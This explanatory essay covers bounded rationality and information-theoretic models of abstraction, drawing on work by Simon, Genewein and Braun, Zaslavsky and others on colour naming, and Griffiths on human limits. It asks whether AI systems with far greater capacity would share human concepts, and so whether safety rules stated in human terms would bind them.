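# Why bounded agents rely on abstractions, and what that implies for AI systems with far greater capacity

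## What are abstractions, and what is a bounded agent?

An abstraction maps many detailed states of the world to one description, keeping some information about those states and discarding the rest. For example, a red plastic garden chair and an oak dining chair differ in colour, material and weight, but calling both "chairs" discards those differences and keeps little more than the fact that a person can sit on them. Mathematicians call such a map many-to-one because it sends different inputs to the same output, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂) even though x₁ and x₂ differ. The output alone is therefore not enough to tell which input produced it.

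A bounded agent is an agent with finite data, memory, computation, time or communication. Every person, every firm and every AI system built so far is one. Such an agent cannot attend to every difference between situations, so it treats many of them as the same. This matters for AI safety because people write rules for AI systems in words like "harm", "consent" and "out of scope", which name abstractions formed by people with human limits. An agent's capacity is the amount of information, in bits, that it can carry from observation to decision. An AI system with far greater capacity than a person might divide up the world differently.

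An agent's ontology is the set of things, properties and relations it uses to model the world. A simple thermostat's ontology contains one room with one property, which is either "too cold" or "warm enough", so there are two possible states. Adding a humidity sensor with two readings makes four. The ontology of a person in the same room includes furniture, other people, and relations such as "is sitting on".

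The most useful part of an agent's model is often a latent variable, a quantity that the agent can't observe directly but that explains its observations. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Somebody draws a coin at random, flips it ten times out of sight and reports nine heads. The latent variable is which coin was drawn. The fair coin gives exactly nine heads in about 1% of such runs and the loaded coin in about 39%, so the listener can be about 97.5% sure that the coin was the loaded one.

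### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The bit is the unit for counting distinctions. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities that can be distinguished. Two bits distinguish four possibilities, and ten bits distinguish 1,024 (Gregory Chaitin, *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*). *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates the scale with the game Twenty Questions, in which twenty well-chosen yes/no questions yield 20 bits, enough to pick one item out of about a million.

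Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is about something, in bits. If the possible outcomes x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The loaded coin has about 0.47 bits, because anyone who knows its bias can usually guess the result.

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. It is the uncertainty about X before learning Y, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

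I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

A roll of a fair six-sided die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If a friend looks at the roll and reports only "even", three faces remain possible. That leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the report carried 1 bit.

"Even or odd" is itself an abstraction, a map from the die's six states to two. It keeps 1 bit of information about the roll and discards 1.58. Whether that loss matters depends on what the agent wants to do. An agent betting on even against odd needs only the bit that was kept. But if the bet is on whether the roll is above three, knowing "even or odd" is nearly useless, because it supplies about 0.08 of the one bit the agent needs.

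Abstractions in machines can discard far more information than this. Zheng and Meister cite AlexNet, an early neural network for recognising images, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It reduced each photograph from about 1.2 million bits to a category label of about 10 bits.

### The unlimited reasoner and the limited one

The classic picture of an agent with no limits comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In his 1814 *Essay on probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every being at one instant, and could analyse all of this data. A single formula would then give it the motion of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom, and "nothing would be uncertain". This intelligence became known as Laplace's demon. According to The Information Philosopher's *Pierre-Simon, Marquis de Laplace*, Laplace was extending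 an idea of Leibniz. In the terms above, the demon's entropy about the future is zero.

Laplace assumed that the world is deterministic, so he treated uncertainty as a fact about the person who is uncertain. He wrote that the path of one molecule of air is as regular as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance. He thought astronomy was the closest people had come to the demon's position. Alexis Clairaut had worked out, "after immense calculations", how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759, which observation bore out. Even so, Laplace held that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described.

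Economists long used a milder version of the same ideal. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon explained that the textbook "economic man" would have to attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know which outcome each action will bring, or at least the probabilities. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed studying instead a "choosing organism of limited knowledge and ability", which deliberately simplifies its model of a situation until the model fits its computing capacity.

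His examples are abstractions in the sense used here. A man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable. He treats any offer of at least that much as satisfactory and any lower offer as unsatisfactory, so $16,000 and $25,000 fall into the same class. He would prefer $25,000, but offers often arrive one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He then needs only a yes or a no, and he can adjust his threshold as he learns what buyers will pay.

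A coarse description can greatly reduce the work of choosing a chess move. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player can instead sort positions into classes such as "clearly won" and "clearly lost", and look closely only at lines that seem to lead to a clear win. In the two positions that Simon tried, this left fewer than 100 lines. Two positions are weak evidence, and Simon said openly that he was working from "casual empiricism". He also noted that the simplified model differs from reality in places, and he expected those discrepancies to explain much of how organisations behave.

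In 1955, Simon wrote of "limited" and "approximate" rationality. The usual term is now bounded rationality, which *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) defines as decision-making and planning under resource limitations. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes two uses of the term. Researchers in the tradition of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman use it for biases, the systematic errors of minds that fall short of the ideal. Researchers who follow Simon ask what it would be rational to do given limited resources. Simon's answer was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough.

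Computer scientists later gave the second use a precise definition. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Unlike the standard Simon criticised, this one can always be met, because it compares a program only with others the same machine can run. By this standard, an agent with coarse concepts may be doing as well as its hardware permits.

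### How narrow the human channel is

Zheng and Meister estimated that the human senses take in about a billion bits of information per second, and that a person's behavior reflects about 10 bits per second.

Measuring the output figure requires an abstraction, because the entropy of a person's behaviour depends on how finely an observer records it. If the observer measures a finger's movement in microns, the entropy rises sharply. The task determines how much detail is relevant. For a typist copying a manuscript, pressing two different keys counts as two different actions, but keystrokes of 91 and 92 milliseconds count as the same action because they produce the same text. Zheng and Meister therefore count only the differences that matter to the task and treat the rest as noise.

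An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, which at 5 characters a word is 10 characters a second. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit of information, because the letters before it make it easy to guess, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and they type random strings of letters much more slowly. The New York Times (2024) reported that the average among 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study was 51 words a minute, or a little over 4 bits per second.

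The same reasoning works for feats of memory and perception in which fingers hardly matter.

| Task | Basis of the estimate by Zheng and Meister | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
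| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | about 2²²⁶ orders, 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters per glance of 200–250 milliseconds | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | information density times speed of speech | 39 |

The highest entry in Zheng and Meister's survey is 30 to 50 bits per second, for recognising objects. "About 10" is a round number for estimates that range from roughly 5 to 50. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the figure for speech is too high because it does not account for much of the redundancy in language.

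Zheng and Meister estimate the input from the light-sensitive cells of the eye. Experimenters show a cell the same stimulus repeatedly to measure how much its response varies by chance, then work out how much of the remaining variation reflects the light. One cone cell can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Taking the input as roughly 1 billion and dividing by 10 gives a ratio of 100 million, which they call the sifting number.

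That ratio compares the most the cones could carry, a billion bits per second, with the 10 bits per second that people achieve at a task. Circuits in the retina compress the signal at least tenfold before it reaches the optic nerve, which can carry at most about 100 million bits per second. The ratio would still be about ten million if measured from the nerve.

Someone who absorbed information at this pace day and night for 100 years would collect about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister put the upper bound on what the brain's synapses could store at about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. If that is right, the rate of intake limits a person far more than memory capacity does. The lifetime total leaves out anything the senses might store in the brain without the person noticing, though Zheng and Meister know of no convincing account of how that would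 happen.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain–computer interfaces, Jiang (2026) argues that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out much of what goes into an action or a sentence. When a skilled solver decides to turn one face of a Rubik's cube, the figure counts only that choice, not the grip, the joint movements or the corrections by touch, although these are fast and intricate. A short sentence can likewise convey a great deal because speaker and listener already share a language and a situation, so the words only have to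 refer to what they both know. Jiang adds that all the existing estimates come from people acting through their bodies, so whether a faster stream of plans runs inside the head is still an empirical question. The 10 bits per second measures the rate at which a person settles on one action among several, which comes close to capacity as defined above.

### The argument in five premises

A rule in human terms, such as "do not harm anyone" or "do nothing out of scope", is a safety constraint whose key words are ordinary human concepts. Other safety rules avoid human concepts. For example, "draw no more than ten kilowatts" refers to a quantity that a meter can read. The worry about rules in human terms rests on five claims, the last two of which build on the earlier ones.

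1. Limits force coarse concepts. An agent that can take in, store and process only a little of the world must treat many different situations as the same.
2. Human limits have shaped human concepts. The distinctions that people draw, and the ones they ignore, reflect what human senses, memory and speech can handle.
3. Some AI systems will have much looser limits. Zheng and Meister already note that programs play the video game StarCraft against people only with their rate of action throttled to a human level.
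4. The concepts of such systems may therefore differ from ours. They may draw finer distinctions within our categories, or draw boundaries that cut across them.
5. Rules stated in our concepts may therefore not bind those systems as intended. A rule against "harm" picks out a set of actions by means of a human category, and a system that models the world in other terms may pick out a different set or find no clear set at all. Researchers speak of an ontology shift when a change in an agent's ontology may leave its old goals or rules without a clear meaning.

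## Why do limits force an agent to use coarse concepts?

Limits force an agent to use coarse concepts partly because they cap how many situations it can treat differently. An agent that can carry only 3 bits from observation to decision can sort 1,024 equally likely situations into eight classes of 128, and must then respond in the same way to everything within a class. Which situations should go together depends on what the agent is trying to achieve.

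Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, worked out which situations an agent should treat as the same to make the best use of its limited capacity. They borrowed their mathematics from the theory of lossy compression, which shrinks files by discarding detail. Its central idea is the rate-distortion trade-off, which gives the least information needed for each level of quality. Quality means resemblance to the original for a compressed photograph, and how well the agent's actions turn out in Genewein and Braun's work.

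### An agent that pays for information

The agent observes y, takes an action x and receives a utility U(x, y), a number for how good that action is in that situation. Its policy p(x | y) gives the probability of each action after each observation. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U(X, Y)] − (1/β) I(X; Y).

E[U(X, Y)] is the average utility. I(X; Y) is the mutual information between observation and action, which is the capacity the agent uses. The factor 1/β is the amount of utility subtracted for each unit of information. This penalty is large for an agent that responds differently to every observation, because anyone who saw its action could work out what it had observed. The penalty is zero if the agent does the same thing whatever it observes.

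Two equations describe the best policy:

p(x | y) = p(x) e^(βU(x, y)) / Z(y)

p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x | y), summed over all observations y.

Here p(x) is the agent's habit, meaning how often it takes action x across all situations. After observing y, the agent starts from its habit and shifts probability towards the actions that do well in y. A larger β makes the shift larger, and Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The equation for p(x) requires the habit to equal the agent's average behaviour across situations. Since each equation depends on the other, Genewein and Braun start from a guess for p(x) and apply the two in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

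When β is close to zero, the penalty for using information is so large that the agent uses none. It treats all observations as one, the coarsest possible abstraction, and takes whichever action does best on average. When β is very large, the penalty almost disappears, and the agent takes the best action for each observation. In between, it makes only the distinctions that improve its results by more than the penalty they add. A fixed ceiling on capacity leads to the same mathematics as a penalty, because each ceiling corresponds to some value of β.

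### Two tasks and one compromise

Genewein and Braun's smallest example has two equally likely tasks. The agent can always see which one it faces, and it has four actions.

| Action | Utility in task 1 | Utility in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for task 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialist for task 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Useless action | 0 | 0 |

A person choosing between a raincoat, a sunhat and a light jacket faces much the same problem in a place where half the days are wet.

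An agent that always matches the specialist to the task scores 1 and uses 1 bit per decision, because its action reveals which of two equally likely tasks it saw. If it always takes the compromise, it scores 0.7 and uses 0 bits. Matching every time is therefore better than always compromising when the penalty per bit is less than 0.3. The agent can also use less than 1 bit by favouring the right specialist without choosing it every time, which keeps the specialists worthwhile at somewhat higher penalties.

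The exact switching point follows from the equation for p(x | y). Taking logarithms gives ln[p(x | y) / p(x)] = βU(x, y) − ln Z(y). Substituting this into the quantity that the agent maximises leaves a net score of (1/β) ln Z(y) in each situation, so the policy with the larger Z wins. Z(y) is the average of e^(βU) over the agent's habitual actions. An agent that uses each specialist half the time has Z = ½e^β + ½ in both tasks, and one that always uses the compromise has Z = e^(0.7β). The two policies break even when

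½e^β + ½ = e^(0.7β).

The solution is β ≈ 1.80, or 1/β ≈ 0.555. This agrees with Genewein and Braun's simulation, in which the agent changed policy at about 0.55. The logarithms are natural, so 1/β is the utility subtracted for about 1.44 bits of information. At the switch, this is about 0.38 units of utility per bit.

| β | Price of one bit | Best policy | Bits used | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
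| 100 | 0.007 | Right specialist every time | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.23 | Right specialist 95% of the time | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Just above 1.80 | 0.38 | Right specialist 86% of the time | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Just below 1.80 | 0.38 | Compromise every time | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.69 | Compromise every time | 0 | 0.7 |

Genewein and Braun simulated the cases β = 100 and β = 1, and the other rows follow from their equations. As β falls from 100, the agent at first keeps its two separate responses but makes more mistakes, and at β = 1.80 it stops distinguishing the tasks. A limit on capacity can therefore lead to errors or to a coarse concept, and the change from one to the other is abrupt.

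The low-capacity agent always chooses the compromise, but the high-capacity agent, at β = 100, chooses it with probability zero. Since extra capacity can eliminate a response entirely, this suggests that a more capable agent's concepts need not be ours with detail added.

The better a compromise scores, the higher β must rise before the agent switches to specialists. If the compromise scored 0.9 in both tasks, the same equation would put the switch at β ≈ 6.9, where the penalty per bit is only 0.1. If it scored 0.5 or less, the agent would never adopt it, because picking a specialist at random already averages 0.5. As β rises, coarse concepts that work almost as well as fine ones should therefore be the last ones the agent drops.

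Some merging costs the agent nothing. In a larger example, Genewein and Braun's agent colours in cells on a three-by-three grid, and the scoring depends on the task:

- In task 1, each coloured cell earns a point, provided that one whole row and one whole column stay white.
- In task 2, any pattern with exactly four coloured cells earns four points.
- In task 3, each coloured cell earns a point if the number of coloured cells is even.

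Nine patterns earn the top score of four points in task 1, and all nine also earn the top score in task 2. With β = 10, the agent used the same nine patterns for both tasks. It ignored the other 117 patterns that would have earned just as much in task 2, because a separate response would have required more information without earning more points. It treated task 3 differently, because eight coloured cells earn eight points in that task. With β = 0.1, it merged task 3 with the others and accepted a lower score. An agent with more capacity would separate task 3 again, but it would have no reason to separate tasks 1 and 2.

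Genewein and Braun list several things that can restrict capacity, including limited computing power, reaction time and memory. They also list small samples and noisy signals, which more computing power doesn't fix. Their model leaves out the effort of finding a good habit p(x). This hardly matters for a problem with two tasks, but in planning, finding a good simplification can be harder than solving the original problem.

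### Planning with a simplified map

The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of decisions in each plan. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, 2017) extends the same model to an agent finding its way across a grid. With a small β, the agent looks for one action that does well on average across the whole map, instead of a separate action for each square. It can also switch to a coarser view in which each large cell stands for four squares. The designers laid out these cells beforehand, so the agent is using coarse concepts that people gave it.

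In *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints*, Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2020) made the map depend on the agent's computing resources. Their method splits a region into smaller cells only if the added information about obstacles is worth the extra bits. They also proved that the planned path never gets worse as the map becomes finer. An agent with few resources gets a rough map and a passable route, and can improve both if it has more resources.

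People seem to simplify in a similar way. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that a person planning a route first selects a few features of the situation, which they call a construal, and then plans as if nothing else were there. The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

where π_c is the best plan for the simplified situation, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real one, and C(c) is the number of features in the construal. This has the same form as Genewein and Braun's model, with a count of features in place of bits. A construal is also an abstraction in the sense used here, because two situations that differ only in an ignored feature look the same to the planner.

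In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, each with seven obstacles. In the model, the planner loses one point for each step and one for each obstacle it keeps in mind. An obstacle is therefore worth including only if ignoring it would lose the planner more than one point. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. Ho and colleagues sorted the obstacles by whether the model was likely to include them or leave them out. This split matched the split between high and low awareness well (an effect size of 0.52, large by the usual convention).

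To test whether awareness only reflects which obstacles people passed on the way, Ho and colleagues designed mazes where some obstacles lay far from the best path but still mattered to the plan, for example by blocking a shortcut. The obstacles disappeared after the first step, so people had to plan in advance. Afterwards, 78 participants saw two possible obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

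Two control groups did no planning. One looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. Adding the model to the controls' answers improved the prediction of what the planners remembered, so looking and moving were not enough to explain those memories. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and the model predicted which ones they would inspect and for how long.

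Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten alternatives, including step-by-step search and simple distance from the start or goal. On each of nine measures, removing the construal predictions from a combined model worsened the fit more than removing any alternative, or all but one. This is good evidence that people simplify according to what is useful for the plan, but it doesn't show how they find those simplifications. To make its predictions, the model computed a full plan for each of the 128 subsets of the seven obstacles. An agent with limited capacity couldn't save effort this way, and Ho and colleagues say that their procedure is not an account of the mental process.

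In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure that takes less computation. Their model starts simulating what will happen and uses the simulation to choose where to look next. It adds an object to its representation only when the search finds one that the simulation will need. The model encodes a small share of the objects and still makes useful predictions. If people work like this, they never have to compare whole simplifications, so the computation that Genewein and Braun left out may be small in practice.

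### Colour words as compression

People also have to fit their concepts into words, and a language has far fewer words than there are things to describe. Colour is a convenient test case because researchers can measure how similar two colours look. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, along with similar data for American English.

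In their model, a speaker has a particular colour in mind, but only roughly, because human vision blurs neighbouring shades. She says a word, and the listener uses it to guess the colour. Let M be the speaker's rough impression, W the word and U the colour itself. The complexity of a language's colour terms is I(M; W), the number of bits about the impression that the word carries. Their accuracy is I(W; U), the number of bits that the word gives the listener about the colour. An efficient language minimises

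I(M; W) − β I(W; U).

A higher β again favours finer distinctions. At β = 1, the best language has a single colour word, so the listener learns nothing from hearing it. At very high values, every chip has its own name. As β rises, new categories appear at particular values, much as the two-task agent suddenly began to tell its tasks apart.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found the value of β that best fit each language and measured how far the language fell short of the best possible trade-off. The average shortfall was 0.18 bits, compared with 0.70 under a rival theory that measures complexity by the number of colour terms. The fitted β averaged only 1.03, so the languages lie near the coarse end of the range, where an extra bit of complexity still adds a lot of accuracy.

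Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether almost any sensible set of colour words would do as well as the real ones. They shifted each language's categories around the colour wheel to produce 39 imaginary variants per language. The real language beat all of its variants in 93% of cases and most of them in the rest.

The theory also needs an assumption about how often people want to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred these frequencies from the naming data, which risks circularity, so they tested the result on languages left out of the estimate. When they instead assumed that every colour comes up equally often, the shortfall rose to 0.24 bits. The theory also predicts that a yellow category appears first, followed by black, white and red, but the languages with the fewest terms have black, white and red and no dominant yellow.

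Artificial systems under similar pressure also develop efficient colour words. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one network had to help the other pick out a colour. The networks developed codes that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. The researchers attributed this to the use of discrete symbols, which limit how much information a message can carry, and concluded that efficient colour categories don't depend on human biology. The experiment supports the claim that limits produce coarse categories, and it shows that some of those limits come from the channel between agents, however large the agents are.

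### Are human concepts the best that human limits allow?

Genewein and Braun show mathematically that an ideal agent with limited capacity treats some different situations as the same. Whether people group situations in the same way is an empirical question. Psychologists who practise resource-rational analysis start by assuming that the mind makes the best use of its limited resources.

Critics can object that this assumption is too easy to satisfy. As Ortega and colleagues point out in a footnote, "optimal" means optimal relative to some objective, and one can construct an objective that any given behaviour maximises. In the two-task problem, always taking the compromise is optimal if β is 1, and always matching the specialist to the task is optimal if β is 100. A psychologist who chooses β after watching someone's behaviour has therefore not explained that behaviour. A psychologist who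 can also adjust the utilities can make even the useless action look optimal.

Lieder and Griffiths defend the method as a way to narrow down the mental mechanisms that might explain a behaviour, since infinitely many could produce it. Knowledge of the mind's limits rules out some of them but leaves a vast number. Assuming that the mind is rational rules out others, though Lieder and Griffiths concede that this assumption "sometimes points modelers in the wrong direction". They propose using both together. The limits are supposed to reflect what is known about the brain's anatomy, physiology and energy use, and to stay fixed while the psychologist works out the best strategy. This answers the objection only to the extent that researchers do fix the limits from independent evidence.

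They also defend some apparent errors as good strategies used in the wrong setting. People's habits may suit an environment unlike the laboratory, or people may have a goal the experimenter didn't consider. Such explanations can be correct, but each gives the modeller something else to adjust when a prediction fails.

The maze and colour studies hold up fairly well against this objection. Ho and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, with the penalty for each obstacle already set. Zaslavsky and colleagues adjusted one number per language and used it to predict how speakers would name hundreds of chips. Either study could have failed, so their results support the claim that people are close to optimal in these two tasks, given plausible assumptions about the penalties.

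Very different vocabularies can be close to optimal, however. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial colour vocabularies with between three and ten words each. They placed the centre of each category at random and assigned each word mainly to the colours near its centre. All the vocabularies were highly efficient by Zaslavsky and colleagues' measure, and they tended to be more efficient than human ones. This was true even of the 38% that were unlike the vocabulary of any language in the World Color Survey.

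Many other ways of dividing up colour do at least as well as those found in real languages, which undermines any attempt to infer human concepts from human limits. The earlier study had suggested that human categories were special, because the shifted variants did worse than real languages. Efficiency rules out most possible vocabularies, but something else must determine which of the remaining ones people use.

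Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the missing factor is how language passes from one generation to the next. In their simulation, a neural network learned colour words from 300 examples produced by its predecessor, used the words in a guessing game with a partner, and then produced examples for its successor. They ran the simulation from each of the 302 efficient but unfamiliar vocabularies. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and efficiency improved slightly. Learning without the game tended to produce vocabularies that were too simple, and about 6% of them collapsed into a single word. The game without successive generations produced vocabularies more complex than human ones.

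With only three colour words, the simulation usually settled on categories like those of real three-word languages, which differ from the theoretical optimum. Carlsson and colleagues infer that real languages may have stopped at a good solution that was easier to reach. If so, human colour concepts depend on history as well as capacity, and an AI system with our limits could still end up with different ones. Chaabouni and colleagues' networks, for example, developed efficient colour categories that didn't always resemble human ones.

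Colour is also an unusually easy case. Carlsson and colleagues cite studies that found similar efficiency in kinship terms, names of containers and seasons, number words, pronouns and modal verbs. None of these studies covers words like "harm" or "consent". To test them the same way, researchers would need a measure of how similar two harms are, like the measured distance between two colours, and an estimate of how often people need to distinguish them.

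## Which of these limits would more computing power remove?

More computing power would loosen many of the limits on human thinking, but not all of them. It can't supply data that an agent never collected, and the agent would still be part of the world it is trying to model.

### Three human limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argued that three limits explain much of what is distinctive about human thinking. People have limited time, so they must learn from little data. Each person has a single brain with fixed processing power. And people can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths argued that machines need not share these limits, so they need not think in the ways the limits produce.

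People have to learn to recognise a tiger from few examples because they would not survive long enough to see thousands, and even a long life contains less than a million hours of experience. The developers of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained it on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Griffiths calculated that a person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need over 5,000 years to say that many words. A learner with little data depends heavily on its inductive bias, which is everything that influences its conclusions apart from the data. Engineers can often collect more data instead of building in a better bias.

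Griffiths argued that people break problems into subgoals because their computation is limited, and that an agent with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal. He cited Go experts who found some moves by AI programs alien because they couldn't tell what the moves were for. The programs chose those moves because they slightly improved their prospects many moves later. This only partly supports his argument, because Go programs can't search to the end of most games either. AlphaGo, which beat one of the best human players, relied partly on a neural network's estimate of who was winning. It may have used intermediate concepts that the experts couldn't identify.

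Griffiths's other example is the Rubik's cube, which has about 43 quintillion arrangements. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, although no arrangement needs more than 20. These solvers memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of turns and work through subgoals, such as completing one side. Griffiths noted that the shortest solutions have little structure for a person to learn. He described them as stored in a gigantic lookup table, whereas a short booklet can explain a human method.

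The proof that 20 moves are enough didn't use such a table, which would fill 43 million terabytes at one byte per arrangement. In *God's Number is 20*, Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010) divided the arrangements into about 2.2 billion sets of 19.5 billion each. Symmetry and other shortcuts left about 56 million sets to solve. They accepted any solution of 20 moves or fewer for each arrangement, and the calculation took about 35 years of processor time. At the speeds they reported, finding the shortest solution every time would have taken 500 times as long, roughly 17,000 years of processor time.

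The team was therefore satisficing, in Simon's sense, with a very large computer. The team's sets were also abstractions, because each grouped billions of arrangements. They came from the mathematics of the moves rather than from visible features such as a finished side. In this case, more computation replaced the human abstraction with another one.

The limit on communication is the easiest for machines to escape. Engineers can copy what one system has learned into another, or train a single system on experience that many copies gather in parallel. People have to rely on teaching, writing and language, which Griffiths saw as ways around the barrier between brains. Machines that exchange data directly might not need equivalents of these. They would also avoid the pressure Chaabouni and colleagues identified, where communicating through discrete symbols led neural networks to develop coarse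 colour words.

Some machines will still face all three limits. Griffiths's example is a space probe that must act on its own with little power and a slow, narrow link to Earth. Machines that work with people also face human expectations about how quickly they should learn. His argument shows that AI systems could do without certain human habits of thought, but he offered no experiment on how many they would lose.

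### Missing computation and missing data

An agent can fail to know something because it hasn't done the calculation or because it doesn't have the data. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gave an example of the first problem. Somebody multiplies two huge prime numbers and honestly reports the product. The product determines both primes, because a number has only one prime factorisation, but the listener may need a faster computer to work them out.

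It wouldn't help someone who hears only that a die landed on an even number, because no calculation can reveal which even number it was. Information theorists state this as the data-processing inequality:

I(X; g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here X is the roll, Y is the report, and g is any calculation that uses only the report. Therefore, nothing the listener calculates can carry more than the report's 1 bit of information about the roll.

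In a chaotic system, missing data soon ruin a forecast because small errors grow exponentially. One simple chaotic system starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step and drops any whole-number part. Suppose the true starting value is 0.301 and an agent measures it as 0.300.

| Step | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.301 | 0.300 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.602 | 0.600 | 0.002 |
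| 4 | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.528 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

Two steps later the true value is 0.112 and the forecast is 0.600. The agent's arithmetic was correct, and the only error was in the third decimal place of its measurement.

If the error starts at ε and doubles every T, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, then the forecast lasts for

t = T log₂(Δ/ε).

Halving the initial error takes one more bit of precision and extends the forecast by the time errors take to double. Suppose errors in predicting a balloon's position double every day, and a forecast is useless once it is off by a kilometre. Measuring the starting conditions to within a metre gives about 10 days of useful forecasts, and to within a millimetre about 20. Measuring them to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, gives about 43 days. A forecast for a whole year would need an initial error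 of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷ metres.

Coarse predictions can stay accurate much longer than precise ones. From almost any starting point, the doubling rule produces values below 0.5 about half the time in the long run, and an agent can know this without measuring anything. Similarly, forecasters can say that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day. A more capable agent would therefore have a reason to keep some coarse descriptions even if it could measure far more precisely than people can. Some chaotic systems don't allow such long-lasting predictions, because their long-run averages also shift unpredictably.

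Chaos also limits forecasting more than it limits control. An agent that can measure the balloon's position every day and correct its course doesn't need a forecast for the whole year.

### An ideal predictor with finite data

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, shows the data problem without any limit on computation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain it with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Coin flips determine each bit of the machine's program, so a particular program of ℓ bits has probability 2^−ℓ, which is its starting weight. The predictor discards every program that contradicts the data, then takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

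Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. The program "repeat 01 forever" fits, and so does "repeat 01 five times, then print ones forever". The first predicts that the next digit will be 0, and the second predicts 1. More computing power wouldn't help the predictor choose between them, because both fit all the data so far. If the second program is 10 bits longer, the predictor gives it 1/1,024 of the weight of the first.

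Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of data, and their weights can't add up to more than 1, so any predictor of this kind must give some programs more weight than others. Giving more weight to shorter programs is a further choice, a mathematical form of Ockham's razor, and it limits the predictor's total disadvantage compared with someone who knew the program that generates the data. If that program is ℓ bits long, the disadvantage is at most ℓ bits, however long the sequence. It is measured by adding up −log₂ p over all the observations, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened.

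The length of a program depends on which universal machine runs it, called the reference machine. A machine with a built-in instruction for "01 five times, then ones" would make the stranger program the shorter one. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, notes that for pure prediction, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. The constant depends on the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other. If 500 bits are enough for each to imitate the other, their weights for a given hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 2⁵⁰⁰. Two ideal predictors using these machines might then need hundreds of bits of data before they agreed.

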